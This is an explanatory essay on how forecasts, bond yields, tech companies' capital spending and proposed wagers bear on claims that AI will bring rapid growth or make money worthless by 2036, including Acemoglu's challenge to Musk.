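Economists may expect modest growth because they understand what slows new technologies down, or because they start from past growth rates and adjust too little. Their written explanations suggest both. According to the institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Several also doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it, which is a weak argument if AI can do what no earlier technology could. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have tended to follow recent growth and miss changes in trend.

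The weak-links formula gives a rough check on the economists' growth forecasts. If tasks are hard to substitute (σ = 0.3), making half the economy's output free raises the total by about a third. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 1.5 points a year to ordinary growth of 2%, which gives the economists' median of 3.5%. Making 90% of output free would add about 5 points and bring growth to 7%, the top of their range. The median forecast is therefore coherent, but it implies that about half the economy still depends on people 20 years after machines could do most tasks.

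The top forecasters' answers were close to the economists'. These forecasters have proved accurate, but mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within a few years. AI experts expected faster growth, though some work for companies that benefit from such expectations.

Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Their forecasts may therefore not converge as AI improves unless its economic effects are also visible. The 14% chance economists gave the rapid scenario may already be out of date, because the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose sharply after the survey closed. But even if they now gave that scenario a 50% chance, their average growth forecast would be only about 3%.

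### Why expected abundance should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. When many people expect this, lenders can charge more, and real interest rates rise. Economists summarise the argument in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

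Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3%. If it grows by 12% a year, the rate is 13%. In that case people will be richer next year, so an extra dollar will be worth about 11% less to them then. They also prefer to have the dollar now, so they will lend it only if they get back about $1.13. If θ were 2, the same 12% growth would make the rate 25%.

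Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this argument to AI. They find that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The history is short and the periods overlap, but surveys of expected growth and inflation in many countries show a similar pattern. Expected human extinction would also raise rates, because people would not save for a future they did not expect to see, so a rise alone would not show that investors expected abundance.

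#### What today's yields can rule out

A world where money did not matter would affect bonds even more directly. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a bond payment could be worth nothing to people who already have everything they want. If investors think there is a probability p of reaching that point by the time a bond matures, they should pay only (1 − p) times the usual price. For a bond that makes a single payment after T years, this raises the annual yield by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ T.

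| Chance that money is worthless when the bond matures | Extra yield on a 10-year bond (points) | Extra yield on a 30-year bond (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

The 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7% in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). With the values of ρ and θ above, that yield implies growth of 1.7% a year. The ten-year real rate is the better test of Musk's date, and Stanford's Transformation Tracker rated it only mildly high in July. If investors gave Musk's prediction a 50% chance, that rate would be about seven percentage points higher than otherwise.

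These yields are strong evidence that investors as a group do not expect money to be worthless by 2036. The yields don't rule out that investors see a 10% chance of it, because the resulting one-point effect is easily confused with the effects of government debt or central bank policy.

In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues suggested that long-term rates are low either because advanced AI is decades away or because markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. The second explanation is possible, but it implies that investors are missing a chance to profit. Someone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds now and profit as soon as other investors change their minds, while money still matters.

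### How bond yields react to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which AI companies released models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If investors had been gradually coming to expect abundance, yields should have risen after impressive releases.

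The falls could be due to chance. In one test, if releases had no effect, falls as large as those within 15 trading days of a release would still occur about 4% of the time. Over 30 trading days, the figure is 13%. The effects of individual releases are also hard to separate because more than half the releases were in 2025.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, and the average across all 47 models was close to zero. Because open and closed models use similar technology, the falls probably do not reflect AI progress itself. Investors may expect closed and open models to benefit different people, or the release dates may coincide with unrelated news.

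According to estimates in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases, which suggests that a growing belief in AI-driven growth did not cause the rise. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of it, and news from the Federal Reserve explains none. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, and it would be wrong to count it as evidence for Musk.

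### Why interest rates could stay low anyway

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who receives all the gains from growth. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, workers who expect to lose their wages will want to save more, and their demand for safe bonds could push rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

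The result depends on the model. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the expectation of powerful AI raises interest rates before the technology arrives. Policymakers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has slightly raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity, while Fed chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

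Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against rapid growth than against Musk's full prediction. Rapid growth with a few owners could leave most people anxious enough to keep saving, which would hold rates down. If everyone expected to have more than they could use, few people would need to save, and rates should rise.

### What the technology companies' spending implies

Companies building data centres are risking far more than forecasters do. According to Wachter and Wachter, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They project about $755 billion for 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They calculate how much more productive AI equipment must have become for this spending to pay off.

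They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the companies were only replacing it in 2022. The companies would then have owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. In the model, if productivity is multiplied by m, companies want m times as much equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they have to buy the extra equipment and replace what wears out, so:

total spending = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75)

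Actual and expected spending over those years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the 2.7-fold jump. Raising that 3% by 170% adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or a little over one point of growth a year. This is much more than Acemoglu's estimate and similar to some of the more optimistic task-based ones.

Larger effects require further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030. If both happen, the paper's abstract gives 58 points of extra GDP by 2030, though its introduction gives about 40. Spread over four years, those figures equal about 12 and 9 points a year, close to the pace that Musk's claim about robots requires. But they chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as an estimate, so the spending data support only the first jump.

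Even that jump is only what managers appear to expect. Wachter and Wachter note that telecoms companies in the late 1990s laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win the whole market. To test this, Wachter and Wachter recalculated the jump as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The result ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so rivalry alone does not explain the spending.

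Their paper gives another reason not to rely on interest rates. They infer from share prices that company dividends will grow by about 7% a year in the long run, and they assume that the AI sector grows at the same rate. But in their model the interest rate on safe assets rises by only half a point, because investors are so unsure what will happen that they still want safe bonds. The 7% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that shareholders demand a return five points above the safe rate. With a premium of three points, it would fall to 5%.

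### Why it is hard to bet on the end of money

A wager could show how confident people are without anyone having to interpret bond yields, but an ordinary bet does not work here. If a believer and a sceptic bet $1,000, payable in 2036, the believer would win only if the money had become useless. Refusing the bet would not show doubt, because the believer would risk losing something of value with no chance of gaining any.

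The sceptic can solve this problem by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This lets Yudkowsky use the money before the catastrophe he expects.

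Such a bet works like a loan. Doubling the money over 13 years means interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2.7%, he would have owed about $141 on each $100 at the end, so the bet favours him on average if the chance of having to pay is below 71%.

The same terms would work for Musk's prediction. Suppose a sceptic pays a believer $1,000 now, and the believer repays a fixed sum in January 2037 if money still matters. At 2.7% interest, the $1,000 would grow to about $1,305 by then. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of losing should ask for at least $1,374, and a believer who thinks Musk has an even chance of being right should agree to repay up to $2,610, so any sum in between would suit both.

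In practice, the believer might be unable or unwilling to pay in 2037. They could set aside assets as security, but they could not spend those assets in the meantime, and the point of taking the money early was to spend it. The two sides would also have to agree on what "money still matters" means. And a believer who is already rich gains little from being paid early.

A bet on an earlier milestone, such as whether productivity growth reaches the 6% threshold for 2030, avoids most of these problems because the winner could still spend the money. But a believer who expects a sudden change after 2030 could reasonably decline the bet.

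### Acemoglu's challenge to Musk

Acemoglu proposed a test of Musk's belief that does not require a sceptic to pay first. On 27 July 2026, four days after Musk's interview with The Economist, Acemoglu suggested on X that Musk pledge to give his current wealth, about $1 trillion, to charity no later than 2036. An impartial body would have to approve the charities as effective and non-ideological. Musk replied the same day, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Barchart (2026) reported that he did not say how much he would give, to whom or when.

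If Musk is right, he would be giving away money that would be useless anyway, but if he is wrong, the pledge would transfer a fortune from him to charities. Someone certain of the prediction should therefore be willing to sign, and someone with serious doubts should hesitate.

Musk's fortune, however, is mostly in shares, which he says mainly give him control of his companies. That control could still matter in a world without prices, so he could refuse to give up his shares and still sincerely believe that money will be useless.

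Agreeing would not prove much either, unless the pledge were binding. Musk made a similar promise long before he named 2036. In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. In 2021 he also offered to fund the World Food Programme if it could show how $6 billion would solve world hunger, according to Financial Express (2026). The agency published a $6.6 billion plan to feed 42 million people, but the two sides never reached an agreement.

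A pledge of a percentage of whatever Musk owns in 2036 would be a stricter test than a fixed $1 trillion. His wealth had already fallen from a peak of $1.4 trillion to around $700 billion by the time of the challenge. If his companies succeed, it could grow to many times the amount he pledged, so he could give away $1 trillion and still keep most of it.

Even a binding pledge would show only how confident Musk is. He knows more than most people about how quickly his robots are improving, but he has missed his own deadlines before. A pledge would not show whether governments will share out the gains.

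A better version would let Musk keep his votes and control of the companies. He could sign a contract that transfers 90% of the dividends and sale proceeds from his shares to an independent charity, starting on 1 January 2037. He would give up only money, which he says will not matter by then.
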